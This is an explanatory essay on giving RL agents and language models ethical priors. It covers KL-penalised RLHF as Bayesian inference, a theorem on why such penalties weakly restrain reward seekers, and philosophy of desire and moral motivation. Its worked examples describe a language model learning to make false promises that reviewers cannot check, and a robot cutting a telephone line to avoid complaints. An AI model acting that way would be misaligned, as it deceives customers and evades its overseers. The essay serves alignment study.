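The post's most detailed example is a program that diagnoses patients. The designer wants it to be cautious, because missing a serious illness is worse than a false alarm. The post suggests generating imaginary patients with random symptoms, labelling 80% of them as seriously ill, and training the program on these patients before training it on real ones.

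This expresses a value judgement, that a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, as a false belief about how common serious illness is. The imaginary patients make the program overestimate the rate, and data from real patients will correct it. Suppose the program estimates the rate by counting real and imaginary cases together, and starts with 1,000 imaginary patients, 80% of them seriously ill. If 5% of real patients are seriously ill, its estimate falls from 80% to 42.5% after 1,000 real patients, and to 5.75% after 99,000, by which point most of the caution is gone.

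The designer could get lasting caution by changing the objective instead. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should raise the alarm whenever the probability of serious illness is above 10%. More data makes the program's probability estimate more accurate but doesn't change the 10% threshold.

The post also counts many other things as ethical priors, including extra rewards, fixed rules and network weights that training isn't allowed to change. A commenter replied that most of these were existing ways of training a model on data and human feedback, and that calling the result a prior made the job harder without any explanation of why it would help. The post's preferred method is to train a network on ethical examples first, then use its weights as the starting point for training on the real task. The commenter pointed out that this reverses the usual order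 for language models, where general training comes first and human feedback later, and thought it unlikely to work.

The commenter also objected that a prior has to assign probabilities to models, meaning whole hypotheses that could explain the data. The post instead describes programs that score situations, for example by rating how much respect an action shows. The comic-strip classifier is also a program of this kind.

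This matters when the feedback is wrong. Suppose reviewers at the depot, who never hear from the residents, label all of the delivery robot's trips on the short route as good. A program trained to score situations will learn that the short route is good. A prior over hypotheses could include the possibility that the reviewers can't see the residents, and the robot would then treat the reviewers' approval as weak evidence. The commenter thought learning a prior was worthwhile for this purpose, but the post never mentions errors in human feedback.

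Another commenter objected that the post assumes away the main difficulty of specifying what the system represents about ethics and how it updates those representations. The author answered that an approximation would be better than no ethics at all. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the approximation should go into a prior.

### The pretrained model as a prior

Language models do have something that works mathematically like a prior. Developers first train a model to predict text, and this pretrained model is the base policy. In the common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer, and adjust the language model to earn more of that reward. They usually also penalise it for moving away from the base policy. If π₀ is the base policy and π the adjusted one, training maximises

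E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where x is a text that π produces, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible policy for this objective is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base policy takes the place of the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood of the evidence.

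*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which is short. The objective is the average, over texts from π, of r(x) − β log( π(x)/π₀(x) ). The formula for π\* can be rearranged to give r(x) = β log Z + β log( π\*(x)/π₀(x) ). Putting this into the average cancels π₀, and what remains is

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at its highest, zero, only when π is the same as π\*.

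For example, a customer asks a language model about a late parcel. The base policy gives a curt reply 89% of the time, a polite one 10% of the time, and a polite one with a false promise of delivery today 1% of the time. The reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2. The false promise scores highest because the people who trained the reward model liked it and couldn't check it.

| Reply | Reward | Base policy | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
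|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 89% | 72% | 2.5% |
| Polite | 1 | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Polite, with a false promise | 2 | 1% | 6% | 82% |

With a strong penalty, the model's manners change a little and it rarely makes the false promise, but with a weak penalty it makes the promise most of the time. Halving the penalty coefficient β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice.

The Bayesian agents discussed earlier had priors about the world or the designer's values, whereas here the prior is about behaviour. The reward model's score serves as the evidence, so a high score for the false promise counts as evidence for making it. The update is mathematically correct, but it gives the model no information about whether the promise is true or whether its customers would want it.

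Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They call it distribution collapse, and other researchers have seen milder forms, in which the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. The penalty prevents collapse by keeping some of the base policy's variety, so it changes which behaviour is best, unlike potential-based shaping.

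The formula also separates two ways training can fail. The target π\* may be wrong because the reward or the base policy is wrong, or training may not reach the target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model only approximates what people want. In two well-known projects, the people comparing texts agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Korbak and colleagues also say that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain another team's finding that, during training, reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy.

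In practice, the penalty may also do less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that adding it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base policy. The paper cites a finding that, at the same distance, training with the penalty earns a higher score from the reward model but doesn't produce more of what people wanted.

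### Why a broad prior makes a weak restraint

Designers worried about safety like the penalty because it sharply lowers the model's reward for doing anything the base policy would almost never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection becomes unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what trusted people would do.

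Part of the problem is that a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions people would never take. Suppose a clerk would never send the depot's takings to a stranger, and the imitator has watched the clerk pass up 1,000 chances to do so. If the imitator started with one imaginary case each way, it now gives the transfer a probability of 1/1,002. An agent that makes the transfer for certain then has a KL divergence of about 10 bits from the imitator. With β = 0.1 per bit, the penalty is 1 unit of reward, so the agent makes the transfer if it gains more than that. Even after the clerk has passed up a million chances, the penalty is only about 2 units. It would be infinite if the designer could use the clerk's real policy instead of the imitator.

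The main theorem is about simple events that haven't happened yet, such as the first snowfall in June. For every such event and every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts that these people will do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program because it has to describe the event and the reward. If the extra length is Δ bits, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

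Until the event happens, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so data cannot change their relative weights, as with the dogmatic prior's hypothesis about hell. When the snow falls, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). The agent can follow that behaviour from then on for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

If Δ is 60, the imitator may assign this behaviour a probability below one in a quintillion. But the 60 bits have to last for the rest of the agent's lifetime, and a language model that changed its style by a tenth of a bit per word would use them up in 600 words. A limit strict enough to rule out the dangerous behaviour would leave little room for useful changes.

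More data about the trusted people hardly helps. It can only raise the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A broad prior helps an agent learn. In the off-switch game, a robot whose prior left out the truth couldn't learn that its action was harmful. But a prior that leaves nothing out can't forbid anything completely, so it is poor at restraining the agent.

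The theorem is about an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that training with a penalty exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it. The result also leaves open whether behaviour that earns near-maximal reward is simple in practice, as the theorem requires.

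One proposal is to use a different imitator as the base policy, one that asks for help when it is uncertain. The agent would then stay close to what the trusted people are known to do, rather than to anything they might do. In theory this would avoid the problem, but the imitator needs too much computation to run, and nobody had a practical version to test.

### Do trained networks pursue reward?

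If Wyeth and the other founders of AIXI Labs are right that trained agents will become more like AIXI, the theorems about ideal agents will increasingly apply to trained systems. Cohen and colleagues cite some support for part of this view, Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximately favour short programs, as AIXI's prior does. That would make their predictions resemble AIXI's, but it would not show that they also choose actions to get reward.

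The text-game agents help explain Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target. Each agent consists of two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well they will turn out. After each step, training makes the action the actor just took more or less likely, depending on the critic's estimate. The actor's input includes a description of the room, the objects in it, what the agent is carrying, and the game's last message, but not the reward. The reward affects how training changes the actor's weights and has no further effect once training stops. AIXI, by contrast, receives its reward as part of every percept and keeps predicting it.

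So an actor could learn to stamp forms without representing the reward for stamping them. Wu and Lin's robot is closer to a reward maximiser, because it keeps updating an estimate of each action's future reward and mostly takes the action with the highest one. This is why it went out of its way to comfort babies. But its estimates cover only squares in a room, and it does not represent where its reward comes from.

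Language models are harder to classify. Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation is the wrong way to think about training them. Training on reward without the penalty ruins a model's text, while some methods that move a model closer to a target distribution without maximising any reward work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. In the parcel example with β = 1, a perfectly trained model still gives the curt reply 72% of the time, although that reply has the lowest reward. Cohen and colleagues treat the same kind of system as a reinforcement-learning agent under a constraint. Both descriptions fit the formula, but they lead people to expect different behaviour when β is small or when the agent gets an opportunity it never had in training.

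The dogmatic prior works only on an agent that wants reward, because the agent obeys only to protect its future reward. The theorem about the KL penalty doesn't require such an agent, since it shows only that a certain dangerous policy would score well under the training objective. It doesn't establish that training a network would find that policy. If the base policy gives a behaviour a probability of 2^(−60), that behaviour would turn up about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and training can't reinforce an action that the model never takes. Training might still reach the policy through a series of smaller changes, or a model that could reason about its situation might work out the plan without having tried it.

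Cohen's reply to Turner, about an agent that faces many unfamiliar tasks, applies more strongly to such a model than to an agent that plays one text game. To test whether the model pursues the signs of success themselves, an experimenter would have to give it a way to produce them without doing the task. The milk robot, the simulated cars and the text-game agents never had that option.

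## Can a moral belief move a Bayesian agent?

Suppose the delivery robot's designer gives it a strong prior belief that disturbing the residents is wrong, but leaves its rewards at 10 for the short route and 8 for the long one. Could the belief change the robot's route? Philosophers ask a similar question about people. In the eighteenth century, David Hume answered that reason is only "the slave of the passions".

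David Lewis (1988), in *Desire as Belief*, defends the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that only desires move us to act and beliefs merely tell us how to get what we desire. Someone who believes there is coffee in the kitchen will go there only if they want coffee or something else that is there. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version, which adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire.

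Lewis considers a case that seems to count against Hume. A philosophy department has to hire either Neiss, an affable and fair-minded old friend of yours, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You would much rather work with Neiss, but you vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. You seem to have acted on your belief and against your desire. Lewis replies that you had two desires, a warm one for Neiss's company and a cold one for hiring the best candidate, and that the cold one was stronger.

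A Humean who counts every state that moves us as a desire can say the same about any action, so cases like this can't settle the dispute. It is more useful to ask whether a rational agent who believes that something is good must also desire it. Piller's *Doing What Is Best* describes a rival theory on which the agent must. On this theory, we should be guided by what is good and not by what we happen to want, so believing that something is good is already a reason to want it and bring it about.

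### Probability and utility as belief and desire

Expected-utility theory keeps belief and desire apart in the way that Hume did. In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis restates Hume's view as the claim that our actions serve "our values according to our credences". A credence is the probability an agent gives to a proposition. If C is the agent's credence and V measures desirability, then for any proposition A

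V(A) = Σ V(w) · C(w | A)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, each a complete way things could be. For a reward maximiser, V(w) is the discounted total reward in that world. Evidence changes C by Bayes' rule but leaves each V(w) alone, and the theory allows any credences to go with any values. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that this is perfectly compatible with Hume, so anyone who disagrees with him has to add a further rule.

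Lewis offers his opponents such a rule, the Desire-as-Belief thesis:

V(A) = C(A is good)

Here V ranges from 0 to 1, and "A is good" is a proposition the agent can be more or less sure of. Lewis leaves open what would make it true. If rational agents had to obey this rule, a designer could give them desires by giving them beliefs. If the designer raised the robot's credence that the long route is good to 0.9, its desire to take that route would also rise to 0.9.

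### Lewis's proof

Lewis argues that the thesis conflicts with Bayesian updating. The simplest version of the proof, in his second paper, has four steps.

1. Learning that A is true doesn't change V(A), because the formula for V(A) already averages only over worlds where A is true. This is the invariance requirement.
2. According to the thesis, V(A) equals C(A is good) before the agent learns A, and C(A is good | A) afterwards.
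3. These two credences must therefore be equal, which means that A and "A is good" are independent.
4. The thesis is supposed to hold whatever the agent has learned, so A and "A is good" must remain independent after any evidence.

But ordinary evidence can make a claim and the belief that it is good dependent. Suppose a clerk at the depot has no control over the robot, and let A be "the robot takes the long route today". The clerk assigns a probability of 0.5 to both A and "A is good", and treats them as independent. Then a colleague who knows whether each is true says, "Either it's taking the long route, or it should be."

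| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Long route, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Long route, and that isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Short route, but the long one would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Short route, and the long one wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The clerk's credence that the long route is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the clerk's credence that it is good given that the robot takes it is still 1/2. The thesis therefore implies that the clerk's desire for the robot to take the long route is now 2/3 but would drop to 1/2 if the clerk learned that the robot was taking it, which violates invariance.

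The colleague's remark ruled out only a possibility in which the robot takes the short route. V(A) is an average over the possibilities in which the robot takes the long route, and the remark didn't change their relative probabilities, so V(A) should have stayed the same.

The mismatch can be much larger. If A and "A is good" each start with a probability of 1%, the same remark raises the credence that A is good to about 50%, while the credence that A is good given A stays at 1%. So, as Hájek and Pettit point out, the thesis fails even if it is weakened to say that desire only has to be close or proportional to belief.

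Graham Oddie wrote that, if the proof were sound, it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. Others think the proof matters less. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) treats the thesis as a claim about what rationality requires. A Humean can accept that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, as long as the two remain separate states.

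### Changing the equation

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaces the equation with

V(A) = C(A is good | A)

For the clerk, the right-hand side is 1/2 both before and after the remark, so the counterexample no longer works. Learning A makes no difference either, because the credence is already conditional on A.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer, which is that Price's equation amounts to

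V(A) = C(G | A)

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. To see why, apply Price's equation to a single world w. A complete description of a world settles whether it is good, so V(w) is either 1 or 0. Let G be true in exactly the worlds with value 1. The average that defines V(A) is then the probability of G given A.

This is an ordinary utility function, equal to 1 if G is true and 0 if it isn't. The agent's beliefs give the probability of G under each option, but the agent acts on them because it already values G. Lewis doesn't object to the equation, but he calls it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism" because it gives all rational agents the same ultimate desire. The view he set out to refute allows rational agents with the same evidence and priors to want different things.

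Campbell replies that G could differ from one agent to another. That allows for different desires, but "good" then refers to whatever each agent's utility function rewards, and a Humean can accept that. Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof fails against the original thesis. If the thesis is true, the credence that A is good must always equal the credence, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. In that case, the colleague's remark couldn't have raised it, and the clerk's table must be wrong.

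But Lewis argued in 1976 that no ordinary proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell acknowledges the difficulty and says Lewis's result is controversial. Even if Campbell is right, the repaired thesis has the same form as Lewis's version of Price's equation, so the agent still has to value G already.

Another weakness of the original equation is that it treats goodness as all or nothing. An agent certain that one outcome is slightly good would desire it to degree 1, while an agent 90% sure that another outcome is wonderful would desire it only to degree 0.9. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. A delivery robot with a prior over values already works this way, because it weights the harm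 of disturbing people by the probability that it is disturbing them.

Broome argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this proposal. If so, it can't be used to show which side is right. A Humean can take an outcome's goodness to be how well it satisfies the agent's desires, so a belief about goodness is a belief about how to get what one wants.

### Changing what "good" means

Lewis's proof also assumes that "A is good" is the same proposition before and after the colleague's remark. Hájek and Pettit suggest that its content might depend on the agent's state of mind, as the content of "I am tired" depends on the speaker. If so, "A is good" could pick out a different set of worlds after the remark, with a total probability of 1/2, and the equation would still hold.

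Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because there is almost always some proposition with the right probability. "This fair coin will land heads" also matches the clerk's desire of 1/2, but it isn't a moral belief. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories of ethics give a principled reason for the content to shift. Subjectivists hold that "A is good" means "I approve of A". Some consequentialists hold that the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness by that person's credences, so what counts as right changes when the credences do.

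This would also answer an objection from Piller. He argues that Lewis's proof must contain a mistake, because it would rule out even the requirement that people want to do what they believe is best from their own perspective. Every plausible theory of rationality, he says, includes some such requirement. If the content of "best from my perspective" changes as the person learns, the proof doesn't apply to this requirement.

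However, subjectivism makes moral disagreement hard to explain. If the designer calls the long route good and the clerk says it isn't, each is reporting their own attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for the designer and the clerk, but not for a designer and a robot with different utility functions.

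Subjectivism also doesn't let a designer create a desire by adding a belief. The belief "I approve of the long route" is true only if the agent already approves of it. Putting that belief into the prior of a robot that cares only about reward would only give the robot a false belief about itself.

### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, save the thesis by restricting what the agent can learn. They describe each possible world as a pair of states, one non-evaluative (such as all the physical facts) and one evaluative (what is good or right). If the agent treats the two as independent, learning a fact never changes its beliefs about values. For example, the factual proposition "the robot takes the long route" stays independent of "that is good". The colleague's remark concerns both facts and values, so their result doesn't cover it.

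This would be a poor prior for a robot meant to learn its designer's values. Complaints and instructions are facts, so under this prior they could not change the robot's view of whether disturbing people is bad.

The rule also has trouble with propositions that leave some facts open. Suppose the clerk is sure that taking the long route is good when the road is clear and bad when there are roadworks. If the chance of roadworks rises from 10% to 90%, V(A) falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The rule then requires the credence that the long route is good to fall too, but news about roadworks can't change a credence that is purely about values. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts, which would specify whether there are roadworks.

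Where facts and values do depend on each other, they would rather give up invariance. In their example, people judge athletes by performance in the decathlon, and someone who is bad at sprinting and good at the high jump prefers standards that favour jumpers. If that person learned they would do well in the sprint, they might prefer standards that favour sprinters. Learning that something is true can therefore change how much someone values it.

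Bradley and Stefánsson also reject invariance, because it conflicts with a convention of the decision theory that Lewis used. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains, that theory measures how welcome a proposition would be as news and gives any certain proposition a desirability of zero. Once an agent learns A, A is certain, so its desirability becomes zero whatever it was before.

But giving up invariance doesn't save the original thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson refute, without using invariance, every version with only two levels of goodness. They find that versions based on expected goodness are consistent with decision theory, provided the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. The roadworks example suggests why this might be reasonable, since how good the long route is depends on how likely the roadworks are.

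### What the designer still has to supply

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest other ways out, one of which is to deny that decision theory can express the anti-Humean view. That may be right about people, but it doesn't help the robot's designer, because a Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent is by definition the kind of agent that decision theory describes.

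The robot in the opening example therefore takes the short route, even if it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the proposition that disturbing the residents is wrong. The reward is 10 for the short route and 8 for the long route whether or not the proposition is true, so the belief does not affect the robot's choice.

The belief can affect this robot's choices only if the prior connects it to reward. Suppose the robot expects a fine on every trip down the short route if disturbing the residents is wrong, and no fine otherwise.

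A robot that plans ahead may then try the short route once to find out, as with the earlier false belief in fines. If it isn't fined, it concludes that disturbing the residents was never wrong or, with a looser prior, it might conclude that this particular wrong goes unpunished. Either way, it uses the short route from then on. A robot with a prior over values has no reason to run this test, because the absence of a fine doesn't make the disturbance any less bad by its utility function.

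Two robots could agree completely about what is good and still act differently if they maximise different things. A designer can copy one robot's beliefs into the other without copying what it maximises, so these agents are built with belief and desire separate.

This doesn't show that Hume was right about people. Some of his opponents hold that nobody, or at least nobody fully rational, can truly believe an act is wrong without some desire to avoid it. They could say that the first robot doesn't really believe that disturbing people is wrong, or that there is more to rationality than maximising expected reward, but the robot would take the same route either way.

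A robot with a prior over values is in the same position as Price's agent. Its beliefs about what is good guide its actions because its designer gave it a utility function that rewards goodness. The prior assigns a probability to each account of the good, but it doesn't make the robot care which one is true. If the designer supplied only the prior and left the robot maximising reward, it would use its knowledge of right and wrong only to predict things like when the residents would complain and what the designer would do about it.

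## Do such agents lack moral motivation of their own?

The delivery robot with a prior over values takes the long route because its designer gave it a utility function that counts disturbing the residents as bad. A critic might say that this concern is really the designer's and that the robot only acts on it. The other robots in this report face the blunter charge that they don't care about the residents at all.

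Researchers sometimes describe agents with extra rewards as "intrinsically motivated", but the phrase has several meanings, and most of them have little to do with the charge that such agents lack moral motivation of their own.

### What "intrinsic" can mean

In reinforcement learning, intrinsic motivation often means a pseudo-reward for novelty or surprise. Researchers call it intrinsic because it comes from the agent's own learning and not from the task. A robot with a bonus for trying new streets has intrinsic motivation in this sense, but the bonus gives it no reason to avoid disturbing the people there.

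Others use "intrinsic motivation" for a moral term that the designer adds to the reward. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) defines kindness as "the intrinsic motivation to maximize the reward of a target individual". *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes adding a reward term as a common way to give an agent intrinsic motivation. By this usage, even the flat penalty of 3 a day on the short route would count as intrinsic motivation.

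Philosophers usually take moral motivation of one's own to mean valuing something for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. A person who keeps quiet at night only to avoid complaints values the neighbours' sleep as a means, while someone who would keep quiet even if nobody complained may value it for its own sake.

Even that isn't moral motivation, since a parent can value a child's happiness for its own sake and cheat other children to secure it. A morally motivated person responds to moral reasons as such, and philosophers disagree about what this takes. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, and a sympathetic man who helps others because he enjoys their happiness. Both do what duty requires, but Kant denies that their actions have moral worth. He thinks the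 sympathetic man's help would have moral worth if grief had numbed his sympathy and he still helped because it was his duty.

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend a less demanding view, on which an action has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. On this view, if a robot avoided the short route because people there need sleep, its action might have moral worth even if the robot had no concept of duty, provided that a robot can act for reasons at all.

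### The charge, applied to four robots

The charge can be set out as an argument:

1. An agent has moral motivation of its own only if moral reasons move it for their own sake.
2. The motive must also belong to the agent, and not just to whoever built it.
3. The only thing that moves the agents in this report is a quantity that their designer chose, such as expected total reward.
4. An agent that responds only to such a quantity fails at least one of these two requirements.
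5. So these agents have no moral motivation of their own.

The fourth step is much more plausible for some agents than for others. One way to check whether an agent values something for its own sake is to remove the reward or threat and see whether it still acts well. It also helps to remove the moral reason, here by having the residents move away, and see whether the agent notices.

| Robot | Why it takes the long route | If the penalty or threat goes | If the residents move away |
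|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, with a flat penalty of 3 a day | The short route now pays 7, less than 8 | Takes the short route | Stays on the long route |
| Dogmatic prior | It expects the short route to end all reward | Takes the short route | Stays on the long route |
| Reward maximiser that loses 3 per complaint | Complaints lower its reward | Takes the short route, and will cut the telephone line to do so | Takes the short route |
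| Prior over values, with a 0.6 probability that its trips disturb people | It expects to disturb people | Stays on the long route, even if it knows that nobody can complain | Takes the short route |

The shaped robot and the dogmatic one fail both tests. The reward maximiser does respond when the residents leave, but only because complaints stop at the same time. The robot with a prior over values passes both tests, so it behaves like an agent that values the residents' peace for its own sake.

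Deleting the disturbance from this robot's utility function could still make it take the short route. But that would remove the motive itself, whereas the other robots change course when they lose an incentive. A kind person who lost all concern for others would also stop helping, but that wouldn't show that they had been helping for some other reason before.

A better objection is that the robot's prior is about what the *designer* values, so the robot cares about the residents only as long as the designer does. If the designer came to enjoy annoying them, the robot would learn this and take the short route. The designer could instead give the robot a prior over what is good, but would then have to specify what counts as evidence of goodness rather than of what somebody wants.

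### Testing a motive by raising its price

Mao and colleagues tried to build an experimental version of the first test. Their example is a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the date goes home and the volunteer leaves too, the motive was probably not to help. Even a sincere volunteer will give up if the shifts become long enough, so they propose to measure how quickly helping declines as its cost rises. By their criteria, one agent acts more morally than another if cost reduces its helping less, but it still responds sensibly to cost in morally neutral matters.

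Mao and colleagues ran their test in a simulated orchard with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can reach any fruit and eat any kind. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short one has tried to get and dropping it within reach. A desert where nothing grows separates the red fruit from the yellow, and the researchers widened it to make helping take more effort.

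The tall agent's reward is the fruit it eats, minus β times the amount by which its recent rewards exceed the short agent's. If its recent rewards total 10 and the short agent's total 4, a β of 0.75 reduces its reward by 4.5. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest β stopped helping.

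Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about moral cognition from this because they did not test a morally neutral behaviour. They suspect that the tall agents would have acted much the same with no short agent there to help, which would mean the tall agents were being inflexible rather than kind.

Even with a complete version of the test, it would be hard to tell an end from a heavily rewarded means. The delivery robot with a penalty of 3 will give up at most 3 a day in reward to avoid the short route, and with a penalty of 30 it will give up at most 30. The larger penalty makes it far less sensitive to lost reward, but it would still go back to the short route if it knew that the penalty was gone. The tall agent can also avoid its penalty just by eating less, so its reward directly discourages being ahead and only indirectly encourages it to make sure the short agent gets fed.

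Removing the reward doesn't show whether trained networks like the tall agents have moral motivation of their own either, because reward has no further effect on them once training stops. Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals, because an animal that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value may simply be acting from habit.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, examine the source of the motive more directly. Their agents have to keep their own internal state in balance, as an animal does with hunger. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected its own. Across three simple environments, the agents helped only when their states were coupled in this second way. Like the robot in the previous section that believed disturbing people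 was wrong, an agent that only knew about its partner's distress had no motive to relieve it.

Coupling an agent's distress to that of others gives it a stake in their welfare, but perhaps a selfish one. An agent that helps to relieve its own distress could also relieve it by breaking the coupling, and a reward maximiser would do so if that were easier than helping. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) raises the same question. It proposes that agents draw on their own experience to imagine how an action would affect others, and receive an internal incentive from what they imagine.

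### Could the agent question its own goal?

Other critics focus on whether the agent can question what it pursues. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, a prize-winning essay from AI Impacts, Sparks argues that moral judgement lets people step back from their motives. Whatever someone wants, they can ask whether it would be good, and the answer can change what they do. An agent with a fixed reward function can't do this, because it can't step back from the goal of maximising that reward. A network that predicts people's moral judgements can't either, and it also risks locking in the moral opinions of one time and place.

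Sparks also applies the objection to agents with a prior over human preferences. Such an agent might become certain that people want something terrible. Sparks points out that societies have preferred to keep some people subservient because of their race or sex, and thinks that such preferences should be given no weight even if everyone shares them. An agent capable of moral judgement could be sure that an action would satisfy people's preferences and still ask whether it was right.

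This is a good objection to treating preferences as the final standard, but it's hard to say what would make the machine care about the answer. Sparks admits not knowing what could end such reflection, or how reflecting on a motive changes it. Perhaps the agent should always be uncertain about its goal, but Sparks doubts that a probability distribution over reward functions captures the right kind of uncertainty.

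A designer could set only an agent's initial goals and let the agent revise them by reasoning. The agent would still need a mechanism that turns its conclusions about value into action. If the designer builds in that mechanism, the critic can again object that the motive isn't the agent's own.

A related criticism is that an agent which only optimises a given metric doesn't understand good and bad. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI trained on external supervision lacks real understanding of the supervision's purpose, and that this leads to unanticipated failures. Zeng and colleagues think that a machine needs a sense of self before it can think at all, and want to combine this with empathy. However, such understanding is different from moral motivation. Huckleberry Finn has a good motive despite his poor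 understanding of right and wrong. A swindler may understand the victim's feelings very well, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could use its insight into other minds to deceive people.

### Reasons, fittingness and three proposals

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, offer a more precise vocabulary from the part of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across morality, self-interest and other domains. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A response is *fitting* if it gets things right. For example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders responds fittingly if they do it because people are dying, but not if they do it to look good.

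They then ask what these words could refer to in a reinforcement-learning system. An action can be good or bad according to its reward, and right if it belongs to the optimal policy. A reward is a little like a reason, since it counts for or against an action, but a single number can't represent several reasons of different kinds. They argue that none of this can be called *moral* unless the system has a separate reward function that represents morality.

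Knoks and Slavkovik's account of fittingness loses the distinction that the donation example was meant to show. In a learning system, they call an action fitting because it belongs to the optimal policy. A robot that spares the residents for their own sake and one that spares them out of fear may have the same policy, and both would then respond fittingly. The loss may not matter for Knoks and Slavkovik's main purpose, which is to find criteria for classifying an agent's *behaviour* as moral.

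They apply these criteria to three proposals. In the first, by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is right, 3 for killing if killing is right, and nothing for a wrong guess. It can also ask a companion before acting. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent's expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. So the agent asks, and it kills three people if the companion tells it to.

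This agent has a prior over values. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the agent having a "true ethical utility function", because moral words then have something to apply to. But killing three people can be the best action according to that function. Knoks and Slavkovik also say the agent's policy is only incidentally moral, because the agent chooses it to maximise expected reward. That criticism seems too strong, since the reward here is the ethical utility, and an agent that doesn't know what is good can hardly do better than maximise expected goodness.

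In the second proposal, Noothigattu and colleagues train an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. One policy maximises the game score. Another maximises a reward function inferred from demonstrations by players who spare the ghosts, and a third component chooses between the policies at each step. Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling any of this moral. Because the inferred reward mixes points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, it represents neither morality nor the game.

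They are more favourable to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give an agent a separate reward function for each of several values and rank the values, so that the agent satisfies the highest-ranked value first, then the next. Several reward functions can represent several reasons, such as the residents' sleep and a promise to a customer. But the ranking is fixed, while which reason matters more can depend on the case. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a lesser benefit to the child might not. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also count "achievement", or success at the agent's own task, as a moral value, so the agent learns to put its task ahead of morality wherever achievement outranks another value.

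### Can a reward learner deserve praise or blame?

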